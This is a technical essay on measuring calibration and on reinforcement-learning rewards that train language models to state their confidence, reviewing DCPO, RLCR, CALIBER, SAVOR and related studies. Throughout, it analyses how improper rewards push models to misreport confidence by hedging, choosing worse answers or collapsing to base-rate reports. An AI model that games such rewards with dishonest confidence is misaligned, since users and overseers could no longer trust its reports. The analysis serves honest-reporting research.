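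The other incentive is to exaggerate uncertainty, which Qiao and Zhao call hedging. Suppose half the events have a true probability of 0.2 and the other half have 0.8. Honest reports have a U-calibration error of order √*N*. Reporting 0.4 and 0.6 instead makes the expected error shrink exponentially as *N* grows.

The difference comes from chance variation. A decision-maker whose threshold for acting is just above 0.2 ignores every event honestly reported at 0.2. If slightly more than 20 percent of those events happen, ignoring them was a mistake in hindsight. If the same events are reported at 0.4, a decision-maker with a threshold just above 0.4 makes this mistake only if more than 40 percent of them happen, which is almost impossible in a large sample.

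Noise in the true probabilities does not remove this incentive. Honest reports still have an error of at least order *N*^(1/3), while the error of the hedged reports stays exponentially small. ECE does detect this lie, because reporting 0.4 for events that happen 20 percent of the time gives an error of about 0.2.

### Choosing a worse answer

A classifier or language model usually chooses an answer and then reports how likely that answer is to be right. Lu and colleagues found that being able to choose the answer creates another incentive for dishonesty, even under a measure that is truthful for a fixed set of events.

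Suppose a classifier must choose among ten animals, and each image has a 50 percent chance of being a cat, a 40 percent chance of being a dog and a 10 percent chance of being a fox. An honest classifier picks "cat" with a confidence of 0.5. A dishonest one gives all ten animals a probability of 0.1, and the tie-breaking rule happens to select "fox", for which a confidence of 0.1 is accurate. Over *N* images, the expected squared calibration error is 0.25/*N* for the honest classifier and 0.09/*N* for the dishonest one.

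Both confidences are correct, so all the remaining error comes from the randomness of the outcomes. This error is *p*(1 − *p*) for an answer with probability *p* of being right. A forecaster can't change it for a fixed event, but a classifier can lower it by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The Brier score of the stated confidence has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding a small penalty for wrong answers.

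They also tested how the number of bins affects comparisons between real classifiers. They trained a small image classifier 40 times on different amounts of data from CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, and evaluated versions from throughout training on 5,000 test images. With 2,000 bins, ranking the versions by ECE gave almost the same order as ranking them by classification error, with a rank correlation of 0.97. With 20 bins the correlation was −0.01. With 5 bins it was −0.28, so more accurate versions tended to look worse calibrated.

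Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to ECE not being truthful. But accuracy and calibration are different properties, so a good measure of calibration does not have to rank classifiers by accuracy. With 2,000 bins for 5,000 images, many bins hold few answers, so ECE partly measures the randomness of single outcomes. One of their truthful measures, which checks each class separately, had a correlation of at least 0.88 for all three numbers of bins. The correlation for the other, which uses only the top answer, fell from above 0.99 with 2,000 bins to 0.27 with 5.

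### Calibration without knowledge

Researchers doubted calibration as a measure of skill long before these results. Hartline and colleagues cite DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) for the point that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Seidenfeld asked whether there can be good reasons to judge one set of probability statements more reliable than another, and examined calibration as a possible reason.

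Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without any knowledge of the events. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. If the forecaster cannot randomise, Nature can prevent calibration, for example by making it rain whenever the method gives a probability below 0.5 and keeping the day dry otherwise. Every report is then wrong by at least 0.5, always in the same direction for a given report, so the errors don't cancel. If the forecaster can randomise, calibration is possible even when Nature knows the method, because Nature cannot know which number the method will produce on a given day.

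Qiao and Zhao outline a short proof by Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*. It has three steps:

1. The forecaster uses only a finite list of probabilities, such as multiples of 0.01. Over a fixed number of days, both players then have finitely many strategies.
2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, one randomised method will work against every strategy of Nature, provided that for each strategy the forecaster could do well if they knew it in advance.
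3. A forecaster who knows Nature's strategy can calculate the true chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest value on the list. Over many days, this gives a low calibration error.

Honest forecasting appears in the third step, but only as part of the proof. The theorem's method uses only past reports and outcomes.

This kind of calibration takes many forecasts. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, Foster and Vohra's method has a total error of order *N*^(2/3), so ECE falls by a factor of ten when the number of forecasts rises a thousandfold. Qiao and Zhao cite later work showing that no method can guarantee that total error grows more slowly than about *N*^0.54.

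Foster (1999) points out in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* that the result holds even when the events are an opponent's actions. Foster and Hart later derived all of these results from forecast hedging, their name for the principle behind the earlier coin toss between 0.4 and 0.8. Unlike the hedging that Qiao and Zhao describe, forecast hedging doesn't depend on exaggerating uncertainty.

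### Calibration as a necessary test

Bad calibration can be strong evidence that something is wrong, even though good calibration is only weak evidence of knowledge. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, whose beliefs follow the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. If events that a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance keep happening half the time, the forecaster has reason to revise their method. Haghtalab and colleagues call calibration a "common minimum requirement" for useful forecasts.

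Calibration also protects people who use forecasts. Qiao and Zhao explain that someone who acts on perfectly calibrated forecasts does at least as well as someone who acts on the base rate alone. Base-rate reporting rightly counts as calibrated, because the event occurs as often as the reports predict. To tell whether forecasts contain more information than the base rate, we need a different measure, such as the Brier score.

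Even a necessary test must allow for chance. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions and ten bins, the honest forecaster had an expected ECE of 0.032, and the forecaster who always reported 0.5 had one of 0.010. If a developer required an ECE below 0.02, the honest forecaster would usually fail and the one who always reported 0.5 would usually pass. If the limit were 0.05, both would almost always pass, and neither would have much to gain by changing their reports. But if the developer paid for every reduction in ECE, the honest forecaster could expect to earn more by reporting 0.5 every time.

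## Splitting calibration error into a reward for each answer

A developer can get a reward for each rollout by applying the absolute gap that ECE uses to one report at a time. The developer can compare the report with the answer's own outcome, the accuracy of its bin, the accuracy of all the model's attempts at the same question, or a mixture of these. This choice determines which report gets the highest reward.

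### The answer's own outcome

The absolute difference between a report and its outcome is not a proper penalty, as an earlier example with a belief of 0.7 showed. In general, if the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|r - y| = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)r = p + (1 - 2p)\,r.$$

This is linear in *r*, so the best report is always at one end of the range. The best report is 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same report.

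The earlier model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half. Reporting those chances honestly gives an average penalty of 0.30. Reporting 1 on the first half and 0 on the second lowers the average penalty to 0.20 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.20.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared this penalty with proper scoring rules. Using recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated shopping task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to state at each step how likely the attempt was to succeed. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.839 with the absolute penalty, 0.864 with the Brier score and 0.828 with the logarithmic score. These differences were within the margin of error. Without any reward for confidence, AUROC was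 0.559.

AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so this comparison can't show whether the absolute penalty pushed them to 0 and 1. In the example with two kinds of question, reports of 0.9 and 0.3 have an AUROC of 0.81, and so do reports of 1 and 0.

### The accuracy of the bin

The most literal way to split ECE is to penalise each report by its distance from the accuracy of its bin. If all the reports within each bin are equal, the average penalty equals ECE.

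Suppose the developer calculates the bin accuracies from earlier answers. The penalty for a new answer then depends only on its report, not on the chance that the answer is right. The best report for every answer is whichever value has been closest to the accuracy of its bin. For example, if answers reported at 0.9 have been right 90 percent of the time and answers reported at 0.3 have, by chance, been right 35 percent of the time, a report of 0.9 has no penalty and a report of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.05, even for an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right.

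Counting the new answer in its own bin changes little. With 100 earlier answers in each bin, the expected penalty for that answer is about 0.007 in the 0.9 bin and 0.050 in the 0.3 bin.

If the model reports 0.9 for many answers that are less likely to be correct, the accuracy in that bin falls and the penalty grows. This limits exaggeration, but it doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy. The model can lower its reports to match the bin's new accuracy. In a large set, it can also bring the penalty close to zero by reporting its overall success rate on every question. A bonus for low ECE shared by the whole batch has the same weakness.

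Small bins cause a different problem. If a bin contains only one answer, the bin's accuracy is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the best report is again 0 or 1.

### The accuracy of all attempts at the question

The share of right answers in a GRPO group gives a rough estimate of how hard the question is for the model. A developer can use this group accuracy as the target for every report in the group.

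Absolute error does much less harm when the target is an average of several outcomes. The report that minimises expected absolute error is the median of the target, which is 0 or 1 for a single outcome but usually close to the true success rate for an average. If a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a question and makes eight attempts, the median group accuracy is 0.625. The rounding matters more for very hard questions. If the success rate is below about 8 percent, all eight attempts fail more than half the time, so the best report is 0. Squared error avoids the rounding because its best report is the mean of the target, which is exactly 0.6 in the first example.

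Ma and colleagues favour group accuracy because it is less noisy than a single outcome. For a success rate of 0.6, averaging eight outcomes reduces the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.17. They also prove that under absolute error, using group accuracy as the target makes the training gradient less variable. Their proof treats group accuracy as equal to the true success rate, which is only approximately true, even for large groups.

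With eight attempts, the benefit of using group accuracy depends on how wrong the report is. Suppose the model reports 0.9 on a question with a success rate of 0.6. Single outcomes push the report up, which is the wrong direction, 60 percent of the time. Group accuracy pushes it down in 98 percent of groups. If the model instead reports 0.55, which is close to the true rate, group accuracy pushes the report up in 59 percent of groups and down in 41 percent, so it is almost as noisy as single outcomes.

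The drawback of group accuracy is that right and wrong answers to the same question share a target. In the first section's example, two of the four rollouts were right, so the target for all four would be 0.5. The right answer with a report of 0.9 would get a penalty of 0.4, while the wrong answer with a report of 0.8 would get only 0.3. A model that could recognise its own mistakes would have almost no reason to report lower confidence in them, because in a group of eight, one answer being right instead of wrong changes the expected target by only 0.125.

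Reports trained this way can still be calibrated, because giving each question's success rate is one of the calibrated grouping policies described earlier.

### DCPO's mixture

Ma and colleagues combine the two targets in a method called Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model reasons, answers, and then writes a number for its confidence. If $\hat q$ is the group accuracy, the target and the confidence reward are

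$$t = \lambda \hat q + (1 - \lambda)\,y, \qquad R_{\text{conf}} = -\,|r - t|.$$

In the main experiments λ is 0.5, so the target lies halfway between the group's accuracy and the answer's own outcome.

Suppose the group accuracy is 0.6 and the model also gives this particular answer a 60 percent chance of being right. The target is 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. For reports between these values, the expected penalty is

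$$0.6\,(0.8 - r) + 0.4\,(r - 0.3) = 0.36 - 0.2\,r.$$

The penalty falls as the report rises, reaching its minimum of 0.20 at 0.8. The honest report of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.24. The reward is therefore highest for a report of 0.8, even though all the available evidence supports 0.6.

The next table gives the best report under several rewards, treating the group accuracy as fixed at 0.6.

| Chance that this answer is right | Own outcome, absolute error | Group accuracy, either error | Mixture, absolute error | Mixture, squared error |
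|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

With absolute error, the mixture has only two best reports per question, one for answers that are probably right and one for those that are probably wrong. With squared error, the best report is halfway between the group accuracy and the honest probability. These reports aren't honest for single answers either, but their average on a question equals the success rate.

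Ma and colleagues prove that the best average report on a question equals the model's success rate on that question, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that DCPO's reward is not strictly proper. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that reward, and the worked case is a counterexample to its conclusion there.

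"Decoupled" in the name refers to the gradients. DCPO calculates one advantage from correctness and another from the confidence reward. It applies the first only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the second only to the confidence tokens, though both still change the same network. Ma and colleagues separate the gradients because they also found that if a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the update that improves accuracy also raises confidence, which makes calibration worse.

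### Results with DCPO

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with eight rollouts per question. They tested it on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and AMC 2024. The table shows the results for stated confidence. RLCR, described earlier, adds a Brier penalty to the correctness reward.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | ECE on MATH-500 | ECE on AIME 2025 |
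|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.115 | 0.665 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.105 | 0.593 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| DCPO, own outcome only | 58.7% | 0.138 | 0.068 | 0.141 |
| DCPO, group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 | 0.038 | 0.433 |
| DCPO, mixture | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.049 | 0.130 |

The mixture had the lowest average ECE, but its lead over RLCR was only 0.011. Its lead in accuracy was larger, at 4.3 percentage points. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-14B, where ECE averaged 0.135 for DCPO and 0.140 for RLCR over the five benchmarks. Raising the weight on group accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the 8B model's average ECE to 0.167, while lowering the weight to 0.25 left ECE almost unchanged at 0.130.

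Group accuracy alone gave the best calibration on MATH-500 and by far the worst of the trained confidence methods on AIME 2025. The model solved about 90 percent of the MATH-500 problems but only 30 percent of those on AIME, where it was severely overconfident. It still ranked its AIME answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.836 compared with 0.723 for own outcomes alone.

The best report under a group target is close to the true success rate, so the incentive doesn't explain this failure. One possible cause is that when all eight rollouts share a target and give similar reports, their rewards are too similar to give GRPO much training signal. A target that includes the answer's own outcome creates differences within the group, but if the reports are identical, the model still has no alternative report to learn from.

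Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, obtained a different ranking when they trained Qwen3-8B with both methods and tested it on the same five benchmarks. RLCR had the lower average ECE, at 0.105 against 0.139 for DCPO, and the higher AUROC, at 0.857 against 0.831. DCPO was again more accurate, at 58.8 percent against 53.9 percent, but training on correctness alone reached 63.8 percent. When the researchers moved from mathematics to factual questions, ECE rose to 0.483 for DCPO and 0.354 for RLCR.

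Four of the five mathematics benchmarks have between 30 and 45 questions. Both teams sampled several answers to each question, but repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence. The two studies support the claim that DCPO loses less accuracy than RLCR, but they don't settle which is better calibrated.

### Why an improper reward did well

DCPO's reward favours dishonest reports, yet training with it reduced ECE by about 70 percent, partly because the model was so badly calibrated to begin with. A model that reports nearly 1 on every question becomes better calibrated under any reward that lowers its reports on questions it usually gets wrong.

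The mixture also limits the damage from absolute error. Suppose a model has an accurate estimate of its success rate on each question but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its best report then differs from the success rate by half the distance from that rate to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The best report is 0.975 for a success rate of 0.95, and 0.05 for a success rate of 0.10. The largest gap is 0.25, at a success rate of 0.5. If the target were each answer's own outcome alone, these gaps would be twice as large.

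Some knowledge of which answers are right can reduce the error further. Suppose a question has a success rate of 0.6, with two thirds of the answers having an 80 percent chance of being right and the other third a 20 percent chance. The reward is highest when the model reports 0.8 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. The first group is then perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 0.1, so ECE is only 0.033. But the error is this low only because the weight λ happens to suit how well the model can tell which of its answers are right. For a model that could recognise every right answer, the reward is also highest for reporting 0.8 and 0.3, but ECE would be 0.24.

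Even a reward based on the absolute error between each answer's stated confidence and its own outcome can produce a low ECE, if the model usually gives high confidence to correct answers and low confidence to incorrect ones. For a model that reports only 0 and 1, ECE is the share of answers that get the wrong report, either 1 for an incorrect answer or 0 for a correct one. If that share were 13.8 percent, the model would have the same ECE as the own-outcome version of DCPO.

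Incentives alone don't explain the distributions of reports seen in practice. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed confidence to extreme values, while DCPO's reports were more evenly spread. On the 2024 AMC problems, Ni and colleagues found that RLCR put over 99 percent of its reports in the lowest or highest bin, and that DCPO's stayed concentrated at high confidence. RLCR's reward is the proper one, so it should lead to intermediate reports whenever the model is unsure. Short training on noisy single outcomes may not be enough for the model to learn the reports that the reward favours in theory.

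The separate gradients also appear to matter a lot. When Ma and colleagues removed them, average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. But their main ablations don't isolate the effect of absolute error. A cleaner test would keep DCPO's targets and separate gradients and replace only the absolute error with squared error.

### Confidence before and after answering

Whether group accuracy is a suitable target depends on when the model reports its confidence. Before it starts to reason, the model has seen only the question, so its probability of success is its success rate on that question, and group accuracy is an unbiased estimate of that rate. After answering, the model can also use what happened during its reasoning, so group accuracy no longer measures the probability the model should report.

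*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give both reports. The first comes before the reasoning and is scored against the group accuracy, while the second comes after the answer and is scored against that answer's correctness. Both scores use squared error, so in each position the model does best by reporting its honest estimate given the information it has.

They compared this method with simplified versions of earlier ones, all trained with squared error and without separate gradients. The table gives the results on held-out mathematics problems. For CALIBER, it shows the report made after the answer.

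| When the model reports | Target | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after | own outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| after | group accuracy | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| after | mixture, as in DCPO | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| before | group accuracy | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| both | matched (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

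For the 30B model, the method that reports only before reasoning has nearly the same ECE as CALIBER, but its AUROC of 0.508 is close to chance. Finlay and colleagues interpret this as an almost constant report, which is base-rate reporting that arose in actual training. They chose each method's best checkpoint using these same problems, so all the figures may be somewhat too favorable.

The tests on other kinds of question didn't influence that choice. Those tests also compared CALIBER with a version that swapped the two targets, and CALIBER had the lower ECE for both models on all three datasets. For example, the 30B model's ECE on the trivia dataset TriviaQA was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones. The evidence was mixed on the original mathematics problems, where swapping the targets slightly lowered ECE for the 7B model. CALIBER was also far from calibrated on SimpleQA,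 a set of factual questions that the models answered correctly only about 5 percent of the time. Its ECE was 0.296 for the 7B model and 0.399 for the 30B model.

Group accuracy was hard to learn from. When Finlay and colleagues trained on all the rewards together from the start, the first reports, given before reasoning, collapsed to a few values and never recovered. These reports varied little within a group, so their rewards had little influence compared with the rewards for correctness and for the second report. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the first report alone for part of the run, which was 400 of the 500 steps for the 7B model.

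The 7B model separated right from wrong answers better with group accuracy than with own outcomes, even though group accuracy gives it almost no reason to distinguish answers to the same question. This can happen because the AUROC in the table also compares answers to different questions, so a model can score well by reporting lower confidence on harder questions.

In ALFWorld, a text-based environment where an agent attempts each task several times, Hathidara measured how well confidence ranked different tasks separately from how well it ranked attempts at the same task. The rewards used each attempt's own outcome, along with a term that discouraged extreme or uniform reports. Over the first three training steps, the AUROC for ranking tasks by average confidence rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four versions improved by a statistically clear margin. The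 AUROC for attempts at the same task was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no clear gain. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, the agent got better at telling attempts apart early in training. Rewarding each report using its own attempt's outcome gives the model an incentive to recognise a failing attempt, but doesn't ensure that it learns how.

### A frequency fixed outside the model's reports

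Bin accuracy is a poor target because the model's report determines the bin, and therefore the frequency that the developer compares the report with. A developer can avoid this by grouping events according to something the model doesn't control.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, did this for American football. At a given point in a game, the model states the probability that the team in possession will win. One reward they tried was the Brier score against the actual result. This reward is proper, but training with it made calibration worse. Each result is a single draw from an unknown probability, so the reward was very noisy and pulled the model towards whatever occurred. When the model reasoned before forecasting, training also made the reasoning incoherent.

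They replaced the result with an empirical win rate, estimated from past games in the same kind of situation. If teams in a certain situation won 70 percent of the time, the target is 0.7 whether or not this team wins. The target does not depend on the model's forecast, so the best forecast is 0.7 under either absolute or squared error. Using the win rate also removes the noise from the single result.

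To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model give its forecast directly or blocked the gradient from the reasoning tokens, much as DCPO separates its two rewards. With direct forecasts, a 7B model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general model not trained on the task. Blocking the gradient kept the reasoning coherent, so the forecast still followed from it.

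However, better calibration did not mean more accurate forecasts. The trained model, the stronger general model and a simple table-based estimator all had the same Brier score. The betting market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the other forecasters lacked.

The target also limits what the model can learn. If the model noticed something that the recorded game situation leaves out, such as an injured quarterback, its honest forecast might be 0.5 where the historical rate is 0.7, but the reward would still be highest for 0.7. A fixed external frequency prevents the model from choosing a convenient comparison group, but it elicits the honest probability only when the developer's groups account for all the relevant information the model has. It also requires many past cases of the same kind, which are available for football but not for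 most questions people ask a language model.

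## Paying every answer in a batch for the batch's calibration

A developer can compute ECE on a batch and add the same bonus to every rollout's reward, with a larger bonus for a lower error. This avoids having to decide how much each report contributed to the error. But training works by comparing rollouts with one another, and a bonus that all of them receive may not affect the comparison.

### A bonus that cancels

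Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, use a shared bonus to train models that answer questions about images. Such models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. For each question, the model produces eight rollouts, each with an answer and a confidence. The reward for confidence in the answer is

$$R_{\text{cal},i} = -(r_i - y_i)^2 + \beta\,(\text{ECE}_{\text{previous}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{group}}), \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

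The first term is a Brier penalty on the rollout's own report. To compute the second, the developer sorts the question's eight reports into 15 bins, computes their ECE and subtracts it from the previous group's ECE. If the error has fallen, all eight rollouts get the same bonus. The full reward also has terms for correct answers, justified abstention, confidence about visual details, and brevity.

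Let $S_i$ be everything in the reward of rollout *i* except the bonus, and let *b* be the bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The bonus raises the average by *b* and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so

$$A_i = \frac{(S_i + b) - (\bar S + b)}{\text{std}(S_1 + b, \dots, S_G + b)} = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\text{std}(S_1, \dots, S_G)}.$$

The advantage is the same with or without the bonus. For example, the four rollouts in the first section had rewards of 0.99, 0.84, −0.09 and −0.64 with the Brier penalty. A bonus of 0.10 would change these to 1.09, 0.94, 0.01 and −0.54 and raise their average from 0.275 to 0.375, so each reward would be as far from the average as before.

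Subtracting the average removes the bonus, so a larger β or a better estimate of ECE makes no difference. Neither does leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) recommends for other reasons.

Multiplying rewards by a shared factor can fail too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that when a group has only two reward values, in fixed proportions, GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of their scale. If a developer multiplied a correctness reward of 0 or 1 by (1 − ECE), the advantages would be the same as for correctness alone.

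### SAVOR's results

Ding and colleagues trained versions of InternVL3-8B, a model that takes images and text, with parts of the reward removed. The last column shows which part of the calibration reward can affect the advantages under the published formulas.

| Version | ECE | Calibration term that affects training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 | Brier penalty |
| Without the ECE bonus | 0.139 | Brier penalty |
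| Without the Brier penalty | 0.188 | none |
| Without either | 0.268 | none |

Of the first two versions, the one with the bonus has a much lower ECE, and the same is true of the last two. The published formulas don't explain either difference, because they imply that removing the bonus should not change the expected ECE. The figures are averages over three random seeds, and Ding and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds.

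The paper says that the bonus "damps the variance of individual Brier estimates", but adding a constant to a group of rewards does not change their variance. The results support the Brier penalty, since adding it lowered ECE with and without the bonus. They aren't good evidence that a shared ECE bonus works, because the bonus cannot affect the model in the method as published.

### When the bonus doesn't cancel

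If every rollout in the batch gets the same bonus and GRPO still compares rollouts that answer the same question, the bonus cancels out of each comparison, even when ECE is computed over many questions. The bonus has an effect only if the rollouts being compared have different bonuses, or if the baseline comes from something other than those rollouts.

One way to arrange this is to divide the rollouts into several quizzes. With eight attempts at each of 100 questions, the developer could put one attempt at every question into each of eight quizzes and compute each quiz's ECE. The eight attempts at a question would then have different bonuses. Another way is to use the average reward of earlier batches as the baseline, so that a batch with unusually low ECE has positive advantages.

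In both designs, each rollout's reward depends partly on how the other rollouts happen to turn out. Suppose two quizzes each contain 100 answers, all honestly reported at 0.7. If 70 answers are right in one quiz and 62 in the other, their ECEs are 0 and 0.08, so every rollout in the first quiz gets a larger bonus for the same honest report. A confident mistake also gets a larger bonus if the other answers in its bin happen to be underconfident.

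As the batch grows, the effect of each rollout's report on ECE shrinks faster than the noise in ECE. When all *N* reports are 0.5 and honest, the standard deviation of ECE is about 0.30/√*N*, while changing a single report moves ECE by at most 2/*N*.

| Answers in the batch | Chance variation in ECE | Largest effect of one report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

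The largest possible effect of a report is about two thirds of the chance variation with 100 answers, and about 7 percent of it with 10,000.

Random variation in the other answers is unrelated to what a given rollout reported, so it averages out over many updates, and on average training pushes the model towards lower expected ECE. But with a shared bonus, larger batches don't make the updates much more reliable. There are more rollouts to average over, but each has a weaker signal, and the two effects roughly cancel. If each answer had its own reward, a hundred times as many answers would make the average update about ten times as precise.

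If the baseline includes only the correctness rewards, the whole calibration bonus remains in every rollout's advantage. Apart from the effect of the other rewards, a positive bonus then makes every rollout in the batch more likely, including the confident mistakes, and a negative bonus makes them all less likely. This adds far more noise than a baseline that includes the average bonus.

Leave-one-out credit would remove most of the noise by subtracting the error of the other answers, but as shown earlier, it would not change the incentives. It may also leave only a weak learning signal. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested a reward of this type, adapted from a method called ORCE. The reward scores each report by its marginal contribution to the correlation between confidence and success across a set of answers. They argue that this "dilutes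 the individual learning signal". The reward performed poorly in their tests, but they did not isolate dilution as the cause.

### Too few answers to measure calibration

With only eight answers, ECE mostly reflects chance. If a model reports 0.5 on eight answers and each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the expected ECE is 0.137, even though the reports are honest. ECE is 0 only when exactly four answers are right, which happens in 27 percent of groups, so the model is penalised for chance in the other 73 percent.

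The error is larger when honest reports differ. Suppose the model can tell from its reasoning that its eight answers have chances of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.8 of being correct. With 15 bins, each honest report is alone in its bin, so ECE is the average absolute difference between report and outcome. The table compares honest reporting with two other strategies.

| Reports | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score |
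|---|---|---|
| honest, from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.390 | 0.195 |
| 0 for the four least likely answers, 1 for the others | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.45 for every answer | 0.128 | 0.248 |

The honest reports have the best Brier score and the worst ECE. Rounding every report to 0 or 1 lowers the expected ECE, and reporting the average lowers it by two thirds. If a bonus based on groups of eight did affect the model's training, it would favour reports that leave out information about how likely each answer is to be correct.

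Comparing each group with the previous one adds more noise. An honest model has an ECE of zero on a question it always answers correctly and an expected ECE of 0.137 on one it gets right half the time. The bonus is therefore usually positive if the easy question comes second and usually negative if it comes first, even though the model's calibration is the same.

Ding and colleagues also varied the group size, and ECE was 0.119 with four rollouts, 0.085 with eight and 0.082 with sixteen. The number of rollouts also changes how accurately GRPO estimates the baseline for the other rewards, so these results don't show that larger groups improve the bonus.

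Pooling rollouts from several questions helps less than it would if the rollouts were independent. A training batch of 1,536 rollouts might contain only 48 questions, with 32 attempts at each. If all the answers were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being right, reporting 0.5 on all of them would have an expected ECE of about 0.01. But a model often gives the same wrong answer every time. If all 32 attempts at each question were right or wrong together, the expected ECE would be about 0.06, the same as for 48 independent answers.

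### Confidence that settles on one value

A model can get a low ECE by reporting the base rate as its confidence in every answer, so a bonus for calibration across the whole set can reward it for doing this. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which concerns models that score steps of reasoning, notes that binned calibration measures can "unfairly reward predictor collapse".

The bonus also gives a model that has collapsed in this way little incentive to change. Suppose a batch has 100 answers, half with a 90 percent chance of being right and half with a 30 percent chance. If the model reports 0.6 on all of them, the expected ECE is about 0.031. If it honestly reports 0.3 on just one of the harder questions, that report is alone in its bin and the expected ECE rises to about 0.035. If it reports the true chance for every answer, the expected ECE is about 0.042. Both changes reduce the bonus,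 but every honest report improves the Brier score.

Collapse also occurs without an ECE bonus. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5 percent of three models' reports were below 0.5. When Qwen3-8B then trained with RLCR, which uses a Brier penalty, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model moved its reports among a few common values, which was enough to bring average confidence closer to average accuracy.

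The paper traces this to how the model explores. The training gradient for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses that value, so if a model chooses 0.9 in 99 percent of its rollouts, even a proper reward changes its choices slowly. The trained model got 39.1 percent fewer answers right on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

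*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step GRPO run on trivia questions, also with a Brier penalty. Average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. ECE was lowest, at 0.121, in the period with the highest accuracy, and highest, at 0.222, in the period with the lowest. The settings were only lightly tuned, so the run is weak evidence against Brier rewards, but it shows that ECE can change substantially while confidence stays almost the same. A bonus for lower ECE would have rewarded all the reports in the more accurate periods, although the model had not learned anything about its confidence.

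These models collapsed, or stayed collapsed, under rewards for single answers, so a shared bonus was not the cause. But once the model tries an alternative to the common value, a proper reward favours the change, whereas ECE often favours staying at the common value.

### Calibration error as a limit on training

A developer could also use ECE as a limit instead of paying for every reduction. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, proposes requiring that

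$$\text{ECE}(\pi) \le \text{ECE}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \delta,$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and δ is a tolerance. The developer would measure both errors on a separate set of factual questions. The usual way to enforce such a limit is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight μ:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[R] - \mu\,\bigl(\text{ECE}(\pi) - \text{ECE}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \delta\bigr), \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

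The weight rises while the model is over the limit and falls towards zero while it is under. Once the model is comfortably under the limit, it gains nothing from reducing ECE further, so it no longer has an incentive to give every answer the same confidence. But base-rate reporting is always an easy way to get back under the limit. The rule also allows the model to stay overconfident if it was overconfident originally.

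Sahoo has not tested the proposal. The measured ECE is one number for the whole model, so subtracting it from every rollout's reward would have no effect under GRPO, as in SAVOR. One solution would be to give each answer a Brier penalty, which would determine the best report, and use the constraint on measured ECE only to adjust that penalty's weight.

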